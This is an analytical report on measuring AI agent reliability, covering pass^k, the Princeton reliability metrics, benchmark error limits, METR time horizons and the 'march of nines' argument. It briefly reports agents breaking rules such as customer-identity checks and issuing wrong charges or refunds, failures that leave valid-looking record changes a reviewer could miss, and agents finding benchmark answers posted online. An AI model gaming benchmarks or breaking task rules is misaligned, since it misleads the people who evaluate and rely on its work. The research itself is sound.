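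Newer models can closely match the two imaginary agents. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 had similar average success rates, at 58.3% and 57.4%. But GPT-6 Astra completed 46.9% of the tasks on all 20 attempts, while Kimi-K3 completed only 17.6%. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about three quarters of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, at 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the tasks every time. Many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid-looking changes to the company's records, which suggests that a person reviewing only the agent's messages would miss these failures.

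Even Kimi-K3 is far from purely erratic, since an agent with a 57.4% chance on every task would succeed 20 times in a row on only about one task in 67,000. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^k equals the single-attempt success rate to the power k only if the attempts are independent. For a whole benchmark, every task would also have to be equally hard. Tasks vary in difficulty, and the easy ones keep pass^k up. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that in the original τ-bench results, GPT-4o fell from 61% on one attempt to 25% over eight. Independent attempts at equally hard tasks would have given 2%.

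(Estimating pass^k takes some care. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard method, which is to take every possible group of k runs from those observed and count the share in which all succeeded. An agent with 15 successes in 20 runs gets a pass^8 of 5%. Raising its observed 75% to the eighth power would give 10%, which is too high on average because chance errors in the observed rate don't cancel out. The method also assumes that earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones.)

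Papers define capability differently, which makes their claims about a gap between capability and reliability hard to compare. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of coding tests, calls pass@3 capability and pass^3 reliability, and finds that scores drop two- to threefold from the first to the second. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses capability to mean the average success rate, which this report calls skill. For Kimi-K3, reliability measured by pass^20 is 76 points below capability under the *SWE Atlas* approach and 40 points below it when capability is the average success rate. The larger gap includes solutions that the model can find but rarely repeats. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests that such a gap can be a reason to train the model further, but warns that pass@k does not predict how well the model will do after that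 training.

### The Princeton study

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only part of what people mean by reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve metrics:

- *Consistency*: whether repeated runs end the same way, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same.
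- *Robustness*: whether the agent still succeeds when its tools fail, when data arrives in a different format, or when the user words the request differently.
- *Predictability*: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), and whether it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong (discrimination). A third metric, the Brier score, combines the two.
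- *Safety*: how often the agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm the violations could do.

They measure outcome consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded on a task. Five successes or five failures out of five score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. The steady agent would score 1. The erratic agent would score 0.25 with endless runs of each task but about 0.40 with five, because a few runs can easily agree by luck. Even an agent that flipped a coin on every run would average 0.2, so the published scores make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are.

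An earlier preprint had the opposite problem. Its formula overstated the variation between runs, so any task with mixed results scored zero, even one with four successes out of five. Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the final version, published at the ICML conference in 2026, corrects it. The team also blocked several ways agents could find one benchmark's answers, including copies posted online.

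The final study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models answered 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. They also handled 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which remained after excluding 24 of the original 50 because other researchers had found errors in them. The models ran each task five times, with random sampling turned off where possible. The researchers then had GPT-4o reword the requests in five ways, with typos and abbreviations. They also made a fifth of tool calls fail at first, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether it had broken any rules.

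Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, averaged over the two benchmarks. The table compares the five least accurate of the 15 agents with the five most accurate.

| Metric (1 is best) | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 33% | 77% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Consistency in time and cost | 0.73 | 0.77 |
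| Robustness to rewording | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Robustness to tool failures | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Calibration and rule-following improved most. The older models usually reported confidence far above their real success rates, and this gap is smaller in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Recent models also break fewer rules, and most of their violations are minor, although wrong charges and refunds are still the most common kind.

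Consistency improved much less. Agents tend to choose the same types of action from run to run but carry them out in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task. Robustness results were good except when questions were reworded. Most agents recover from a server error by retrying, but several did markedly worse on GAIA when the same question was written in casual, misspelled English. The researchers suggest that rewording hurts performance less on τ-bench because an airline agent has only a few possible actions, whereas misreading a GAIA question can lead to a completely different web search.

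Discrimination also improved little, and handing hard cases to a clerk depends heavily on it. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on everything is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone pick out the bad invoices. Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* page shows how weakly discrimination can be related to accuracy. The most accurate agent, at 79%, had a discrimination score of 0.57, barely better than chance, while the least accurate, at 13%, scored 0.73. On τ-bench, discrimination has generally improved, but most models' confidence was no help in choosing which tasks to leave to them.

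Accuracy has risen faster than reliability, a difference Rabanser and colleagues call the "capability-reliability gap". The gap is real, but it is smaller for users than this comparison suggests, because an agent gets the same consistency score for failing a question every time as for answering it correctly every time. On GAIA, the same two agents, one right 79% of the time and the other 13%, both score 0.84 on outcome consistency. If the accuracy and consistency figures come from the same runs, the stronger agent must have answered at least 58% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, and the weaker agent at most about 8%. A user would consider the stronger agent far more reliable.

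The same feature means that a model can become less consistent by learning. When it goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its long-run score on that task falls from 1 to 0, and recovers only if the model goes on to master the task. Some of the slow progress in consistency may therefore come from models learning to sometimes complete tasks they used to always fail. This makes a flat trend less discouraging than it sounds, though a company still can't rely on a model for a task it completes only half the time.

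The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and an AI model judged the violations. Turning off random sampling may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. But Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models on different tasks, where Claude Opus 5's score fell 19 points between one attempt and 20.

### Whether reliability is a separate skill

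One could object that reliability is no different from skill. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report full confidence every time. If so, developers should keep raising accuracy and need not work on reliability separately.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that never errs, but say that current models are far from that point. Two models that do err can have equal accuracy but fail in different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its users can learn to avoid, and the other on a different set each day. A model can also do well on a benchmark and badly on slight variations of the same tasks. The results for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are good evidence for this reply, because their average success differed by less than one point, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at well over twice as many tasks.

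Their reply is weaker where it predicts that models will stay far from perfect because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. A company that uses a model to handle invoices doesn't need it to pass next year's benchmark, and on a fixed job, enough skill eventually brings consistency. A model that gets every kind of invoice right 99.9% of the time has a pass^8 of 99.2%, even if its developers never worked on consistency. So the objection fails for today's difficult tasks but may well succeed for any particular task later on. How much later depends on how hard it is to eliminate the last few errors.

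If reliability is partly a separate skill, the error-cost explanation becomes harder to establish. Its first premise is that AI succeeds at similar rates on tasks where mistakes do little harm and tasks where they do a lot. Equal averages would not show that the AI is equally good at both, because it might be consistent on one and erratic on the other. This seems quite possible, since reliability varies by task even within one model. Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* page gives that model an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. Its accuracy also differed, at 63% on GAIA and 80% on τ-bench, so the comparison doesn't isolate reliability, but it does show that one consistency score can't describe everything a model does.

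How much consistency matters depends on the cost of errors. If a right email draft is worth $5 and a bad one costs $2, an agent that is right 75% of the time earns $3.25 per email, whether it is steady or erratic. Giving the steady agent only the emails it can handle raises that to $3.75, a gain of only 50 cents. With invoices, the same selection lets the steady agent earn the company $3.75 per invoice received, while the erratic agent is unusable. For brainstorming, inconsistency can be an advantage because users want different ideas each time.

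This fits the middle reading, in which AI's abilities differ between tasks and error costs magnify the differences. It counts against the strong reading unless someone shows that reliability, not just average accuracy, is similar on both kinds of task.

### Measuring the last few percent

Testing that would require measuring very low error rates, which is difficult even when an agent performs perfectly. If an agent's true error rate is e, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − e)^n, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. At the usual 95% confidence level, n tasks without a failure therefore show only that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

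| Success rate to demonstrate | Tasks needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 30 |
| 99% | 300 |
| 99.75% (unchecked $2,000 invoices) | 1,200 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 |

A single failure raises each requirement by more than half. By this standard, the benchmarks in the Princeton study are much too small to test for high reliability. An agent that never failed on the 26 τ-bench tasks could still have an error rate of about 11% on airline tasks in general, and one that never failed on the 165 GAIA questions could have an error rate of nearly 2%. Running each task five times doesn't fix this, because the extra runs measure how dependably the agent handles the same tasks and provide little evidence about how it would handle others.

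Wrong answer keys are a second obstacle. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 answers are wrong. A perfect model will score 98%, and a model that really fails on 1% of questions will score about 97%. Anyone who knows the key contains mistakes may blame them for both shortfalls and consider the benchmark solved. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to see which model failures such errors were hiding. They found that the leading models of the time still failed some school-level arithmetic problems, and that the failures followed previously unnoticed patterns. Those models are now old, but the problem returns with each generation because, as models improve, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

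Bad answer keys distort the other measures too. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full τ-bench set with the 26 clean tasks, the agents' accuracy and calibration both looked better on the clean set. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from agents being sure of right answers that the benchmark marked wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve. This is unsurprising, since an agent graded against a wrong key can be marked wrong five times in a row, which still counts as consistent.

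These problems explain why METR publishes time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80% but not 99%. One of the main researchers behind METR's time horizons estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, the same number the rule of three gives. Mistakes in the tasks would also have to be far rarer than 1%. If a benchmark had enough broken tasks to cap every score at 98%, every model's calculated 99% horizon would be zero. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace, but it is extrapolating from the 50% and 80% trends, which are very similar.

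Benchmarks can therefore distinguish a model that is 75% accurate from one that is 90% accurate, but rarely 99.5% from 99.95%. Most of the thresholds for unchecked invoices lie in that higher range or above it. A company can learn more from its own records if it finds out about every bad payment. With 1,000 invoices a month, it would need about five weeks without an error to show that a model meets the 99.75% threshold. If a bad payment cost $20,000, the threshold would be 99.975% and the test would take a year. By then the company would probably have switched to a newer model and would have to start again.

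## How reliability falls as tasks get longer

Success rates above 99% are very hard to test directly. They can be estimated from rates that are easier to measure, but the estimate depends heavily on the formula for how success rises as tasks get shorter. Suppose a model completes half of the tasks that take a person ten hours. Under different plausible formulas, the tasks it completes 99% of the time would take a person anywhere from half a minute to about nine minutes.

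### Chains of independent steps

The simplest formula treats a task as a chain of n steps. The system gets each step right with probability s, and one wrong step makes the whole task fail, so the system succeeds with probability sⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Success falls to 50% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 | step 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | step 69 |
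| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | step 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | step 6,932 |

Each additional nine of reliability per step lets the system do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. A longer task needs higher reliability per step even if the error cost stays the same. Suppose paying an invoice takes ten steps, such as reading the total, finding the supplier and matching the order. The model must get each step right 99.975% of the time to reach the 99.75% reliability that unchecked invoices required when a bad payment cost $2,000.

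This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the system never recovers from one. Real agents often recover. For example, a coding agent that introduces a bug may see a test fail and fix the bug. If an agent catches and repairs nine in ten of its own errors, a 99% reliable step is effectively 99.9% reliable, and the chance of success falls to 50% at about step 693 instead of step 69. Self-correction helps only with errors that the agent can both notice and undo, which are more common in coding than in transferring money.

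Errors can also make further errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. In every round, a model had to look up a few words and add their numbers to a running total. The researchers supplied the facts and the plan, so a model could fail only by executing the plan badly. Accuracy per step fell as the rounds went on, although the steps never got harder. When the researchers varied the number of wrong answers in the record of earlier rounds, models made more mistakes if the record contained more. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. In a single turn, GPT-5 could execute more than 1,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about 430. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that per-step accuracy on a short task can be a poor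 guide to accuracy on a long one.

Voting on each step can make a long chain of steps far more reliable than a model's individual answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi without a mistake. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. Without any correction, a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million to have an even chance of finishing. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and asked it for each move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these often came from reasoning that had gone wrong.

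The arithmetic explains why so few votes are enough. If each vote is right with probability s and all wrong votes agree with each other (the worst case), a lead of k votes goes to the wrong answer with probability

1 / (1 + (s/(1 − s))ᵏ).

If each vote is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes results in a wrong move about once in 970,000 moves, which leaves only a 34% chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of four lowers the error rate to one in 96 million and raises the chance of completion to 99%, because each extra vote of lead cuts the error rate by a factor of about 100.

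But the puzzle suits voting on each step unusually well, because every move has one right answer, the system told the model which strategy to follow, and the model needs only the current position to choose the next move. Like a majority vote over whole tasks, voting on steps also helps an inconsistent agent much more than a consistent one, because voting can't correct an error that the model makes every time.

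### Why steady gains can look sudden

Compounding also makes gradual improvement look sudden to someone who sees only whole-task results. On a 20-step task, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99% raises the success rate for the whole task from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) challenged the then-popular claim that language models suddenly gain certain abilities, such as arithmetic, once they reach a certain size. When they tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition, ability appeared suddenly if only a completely correct answer counted, but improved smoothly if the score reflected how many digits were wrong. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. The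 researchers also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a similarly strict measure.

The word "mirage" describes sudden jumps in an AI's skill better than sudden jumps in its usefulness. All-or-nothing scoring is right for an account number, since one wrong digit makes the whole payment wrong. A company may therefore see a tool go from useless to useful in a year or two even though the tool's developers recorded only steady gains.

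### METR's curve

Few real tasks divide neatly into equal steps, so METR's time horizons use human working time instead. The organisation has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. METR then fits a curve to each model's results, on which the chance of completing a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging gives the horizon at any success rate:

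p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The quantity in brackets is 1/4 for 80% and 1/99 for 99%. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

Combining the formula with the reliability threshold gives the longest task worth giving the model. At the threshold for unchecked use, 1/p − 1 equals V/L, the value of a right output divided by the error cost, so the longest such task is h × (V/L)^(1/β). In the earlier example, V/L was 2.5 for emails and 1/400 for invoices. With a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, the model would be worth using on tasks of up to 55 hours at the email ratio, but only up to two seconds at the invoice ratio. Neither figure is realistic. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours and far too few short ones to confirm a success rate of 99.75%, and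 V usually grows with the length of a task. Still, the comparison shows that a model equally skilled at two kinds of work can be far more useful for one than for the other.

A few failures on easy tasks can make a model look better at long ones. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The formula for the curve puts the chance of success on very short tasks near 100%, but models occasionally fail them. The curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 80% earlier and 50% later.

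METR tested about ten other ways of fitting the data. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail one in every 100 to 200 trivial tasks. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR has plenty of data at these success rates, but the uncertainty grows quickly at higher ones.

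### Half-lives and declining hazards

In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He suggested that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute is the same however long it has been working. Its success rate then has a half-life, as a radioactive substance does. If the agent completes half of all ten-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of 20-hour tasks and an eighth of 30-hour tasks. This model is the same as the chain of independent steps, except that it measures a task's length by how long a human would take rather than by the number of steps.

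Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data in January 2026 with a more flexible formula from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long people live or machines last. On this curve, called a *Weibull* distribution, the chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−(t/T)^k),

where T is the 50% horizon. The shape parameter k describes how the hazard changes. A value of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard, a higher value means that failure becomes more likely as the task goes on, and a lower value means that it becomes less likely. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6. For the people who had attempted METR's tasks, it was about 0.37.

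In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant hazard because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have proved much, since adding a parameter to a formula never makes its best fit worse.

The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The last column uses METR's formula, with β chosen so that the curve also matches the Weibull at 80%.

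| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 (AI) | Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) | METR's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 4 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 69 seconds |

A lower k makes an agent worse at short tasks but better at long ones. On a 100-hour task, an agent with a ten-hour horizon would succeed 0.1% of the time under a constant hazard, 6% with a k of 0.6, and 20% with the human k of 0.37.

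METR's data don't show whether agents become more reliable or better at recovering from errors as they work, because the data record only whether an agent passed or failed tasks of different lengths, not when in a task it went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the rest, and never recovers from an error. It will complete 75% of one-hour tasks, 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of 20-hour tasks. The measured hazard falls because the agent already fails nearly all of the harder kind of task at ten hours, so any further decline in its success rate comes almost entirely from the easier kind. As described earlier, GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others, which suggests that a mixture of tasks accounts for at least part of the fall in hazard.

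Long tasks may also be easier per hour than short ones. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, but they can usually divide a month-long project into parts. If an agent can finish and check each part separately, the project is more like many short tasks than one long one. She doubts that this will work completely, because people working on one part still benefit from understanding the whole project.

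### Why the data cannot settle the 99% horizon

Hamilton could rule out a constant hazard because its predictions differ enough from the Weibull's to be detected with METR's tasks. On an 8.7-minute task, for example, a constant hazard predicts 99% success for the ten-hour agent, while the Weibull predicts about 95%. Choosing between the Weibull and METR's formula is much harder. On a 31-second task, the Weibull predicts 99.0% success and METR's formula 99.4%. Telling those apart would take thousands of short tasks, even if every task had a correct answer key.

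Hamilton found that METR's formula fits slightly better over the range with good data. When he fitted each curve to all the results, instead of making the curves agree at 80% as in the table, the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as the one from METR's formula. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain. The last row of the table also gives a reason to distrust the Weibull at 99%, since a person who can do half of all ten-hour software tasks is surely 99% reliable at some tasks that take longer than 0.4 seconds.

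All these curves also assume that human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two and 30 minutes, and rises roughly as METR assumes outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The ten-hour agent's estimated 99% horizon of around nine minutes also falls within this range, so a small change in the success rate there could move the horizon from two minutes to 30.

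### The trend and its error bars

METR's published 50% horizons for the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth per year. On a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, the best public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours.

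Models' 80% horizons are much shorter than their 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon, while a Weibull distribution with a k of 0.6 gives a ratio of about 15%. If the newest models are similar, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly 2.5 to 4 hours. The ratio varies between models, though. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, and the 80% figure was no better than that of older models. Ord had expected this gap to correspond to a lower k, closer to that of humans, and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate for that model was close to the usual 0.6.

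The individual estimates are rough. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four of them dependably. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven, mostly because it had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks.

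The human times are rough too. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its expanded set, and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this uncertainty affects the results. METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded. Those who failed would presumably have needed longer, so counting them makes the tasks longer and raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. If METR's timed workers were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as people typically differ from each other, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out of the trend. The error might not cancel out if METR used more skilled people for harder tasks,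 which ErnestScribbler could not test.

### Whether high-reliability horizons keep pace

Hamilton's results support METR's expectation that horizons at higher success rates will grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. If k stays the same while T grows, every horizon on the curve grows by the same factor, and Ord notes that k changed little as models improved. METR also found that a version of its formula with the same β for every model best predicted results on tasks that weren't used to fit it. So there is decent evidence that, over the measured range, success curves have mostly shifted towards longer tasks without changing shape.

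A shared growth rate keeps the ratio between horizons constant. If a model's 99% horizon is a thousandth of its 50% horizon today, it will still be a thousandth after another five doublings. When a model reaches a given level of reliability therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose a company wants an AI that gets one-hour tasks right 99% of the time. If the 50% horizon is 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, the company will wait about five months under a constant hazard and about 20 under a Weibull with a k of 0.6.

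It could also wait much longer, because some failures have nothing to do with task length. A model may misread an instruction or lose access to a tool on a task that would take a person ten seconds. If that happens once in 50 tasks, the model has no 99% horizon, however long its 50% horizon becomes. Progress at 99% would then depend on eliminating those failures, and the 50% trend doesn't show how fast that is happening. This seems to me the best reason to doubt METR's expectation, because its formula has trouble fitting the easy tasks that models occasionally fail.

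Evidence from real work is another reason for caution. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. One extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 177 times Google's, so those figures are about 12 and nine minutes.

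Much of that gap comes from the extrapolation, which converts models' scores on a general index of AI capability into time horizons. METR's own measurements two months later reached 27 hours only at 50% success, although on harder tasks. OpenAI's 12 minutes is still 13 to 20 times shorter than an 80% horizon of two and a half to four hours. Real research tasks are messier than METR's, and some may have been impossible as set.

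The difference looks smaller at 50% reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on internal tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. If these figures are comparable, moving from benchmarks to real work shortens the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon taken from benchmarks would be even more misleading.

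### Comparing models with people

A fixed success rate may be the wrong standard for long tasks, because people fail at many of them too. When errors are expensive, an AI must succeed about as often as a clerk to replace one, and the clerk's success rate also falls as tasks get longer. A 99% success rate on a 20-hour task may be higher than any available person can achieve.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces METR's fixed success rate with a human one. It fits a curve to the results of the people who attempted METR's tasks and finds the task length at which each model's curve crosses the human curve. Below that length, the model succeeds more often than the people did. This length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

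Most of the faster growth follows from the shapes of the curves. With a k of 0.6 for the model and 0.37 for people, the two Weibull curves cross at a length proportional to

(model's 50% horizon)^2.6 / (people's 50% horizon)^1.6.

Doubling the model's horizon multiplies the crossing point by about six, because the curves are nearly parallel and a small shift in one moves that point a long way. Models are overtaking people on longer tasks faster than the 50% trend suggests, even though they are not improving any faster on this measure than on METR's.

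The same formula makes the result very sensitive to the human data. If the model and the people both have ten-hour horizons, the curves cross at ten hours. If the people's horizon is 20 hours instead, the model is better only on tasks shorter than about 3.3 hours. If their horizon is five hours, the model is better on tasks of up to 30 hours. METR has played down its participants' success rates because they had little incentive to persist with long tasks, and some gave up on work they could have finished. Employees who have to finish a job and already know the company's systems would probably do better on long tasks, so the curves could cross at a task length several times shorter.

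## The march of nines argument

The more work the last few nines of reliability take, the longer people must wait for an AI they can trust with tasks where mistakes are serious. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of Tesla, thinks each nine takes as much work as the one before, so he expects impressive demonstrations to come years before dependable products.

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview, Patel asked Karpathy why self-driving had taken a decade. Karpathy objected that self-driving still wasn't finished. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986, and in about 2014 an early Waymo car gave Karpathy a perfect drive around Palo Alto. He thought then that a product was close.

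He now thinks a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only its first nine. A product whose failures have serious consequences needs several more. He guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there (2017 to 2022), roughly one every two years.

Karpathy applies the same reasoning to software. A mistake in a program that people depend on can leak millions of Social Security numbers, so he thinks such programs need the same care as driving. He exempts *vibe coding*, his term for telling an AI what program you want and accepting what it writes. The argument adds timing to the error-cost explanation, because the same line of models could be good enough for hobby projects years before it is good enough for a bank.

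Some retellings make the claim much stronger. Superagent (2025), a software vendor, says on its blog that each nine takes as much work as all the previous ones combined. The Technium's *The March of Nines* starts with the equal-work version but later switches to Superagent's version. It also reports that some engineers believe each nine takes ten times as much work as the last. The table shows how quickly the three versions diverge, in multiples of the work needed for the first nine.

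| Work for each new nine | Fifth nine | All five nines |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the previous nine | 1 | 5 |
| Same as all earlier nines together | 8 | 16 |
| Ten times the previous nine | 10,000 | 11,111 |

The phrase seems to predate Karpathy, although O'Reilly credits him with coining it. According to The Technium, engineers have long talked about a march of nines in the purity of silicon wafers and the uptime of web hosts. It calls the equal-work rule "workplace folklore", which seems fair, since Karpathy gave no measurements either. Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, makes the same claim about coding agents, based on experience with software that must not fail. He complains that people see an agent build a web browser that more or less works and assume a proper one is only months away. They expect the last 10% of reliability to take a tenth of the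 effort.

### What a demonstration shows

A single flawless demonstration doesn't even establish the first nine. A system that fails half the time will give a perfect demonstration half the time, and whoever arranges the demonstration can choose an easy route. Karpathy said he is least impressed by prepared demonstrations, and a little more impressed if he can interact with the system himself.

How many nines a system has also depends on what counts as one attempt. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) defines the number as −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. The Technium puts human drivers at about one injury collision per million miles. By the formula, that is six nines per mile, five per ten-mile trip and two per year for someone who drives 10,000 miles. Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same work therefore can't hold for the first nine in every unit, because the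 number of nines the first working system already has changes with the unit. The claim makes more sense if it covers only further nines, since cutting collisions to a tenth adds one nine whether the unit is a mile, a trip or a year.

### Whether each nine takes equal work

Equal work per nine means each unit of work removes the same share of the remaining errors. This could happen if all of a system's flaws were equally common. Suppose an invoice model has 100 flaws, each of which spoils one invoice in 1,000, and engineers fix each flaw the first time it causes an error. After about 2,300 invoices, they will have fixed 90 flaws and cut the error rate from 10% to 1%. Another 2,300 invoices will take it to 0.1%.

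Real flaws vary widely in how often they matter. Suppose instead that the model initially mishandles every kind of unusual invoice in this table:

| Kinds of unusual invoice | Frequency of each kind | Share of all invoices | Invoices needed to meet about 95% of the kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 in 100 | 9% | 300 |
| 90 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 30,000 |
| 900 | 1 in 1 million | 0.09% | 3 million |

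If even rarer kinds of problem continue the pattern, the model starts with an error rate of 10%, and fixing all the problems in one row adds one nine to its reliability. Each row requires ten times as many fixes as the one above, and finding them takes 100 times as many invoices. A few common problems account for most of the early errors, so progress is fast at first and then very slow.

This is a *power law*. If the error rate is proportional to R^(−b), where R is the total resources spent so far, each further nine multiplies R by

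10^(1/b).

Each nine multiplies the total by ten if b = 1, as for the number of fixes in the table, and by 100 if b = 0.5, as for the number of invoices. Even Superagent's version, in which the total doubles with each nine, would need b = 3.3.

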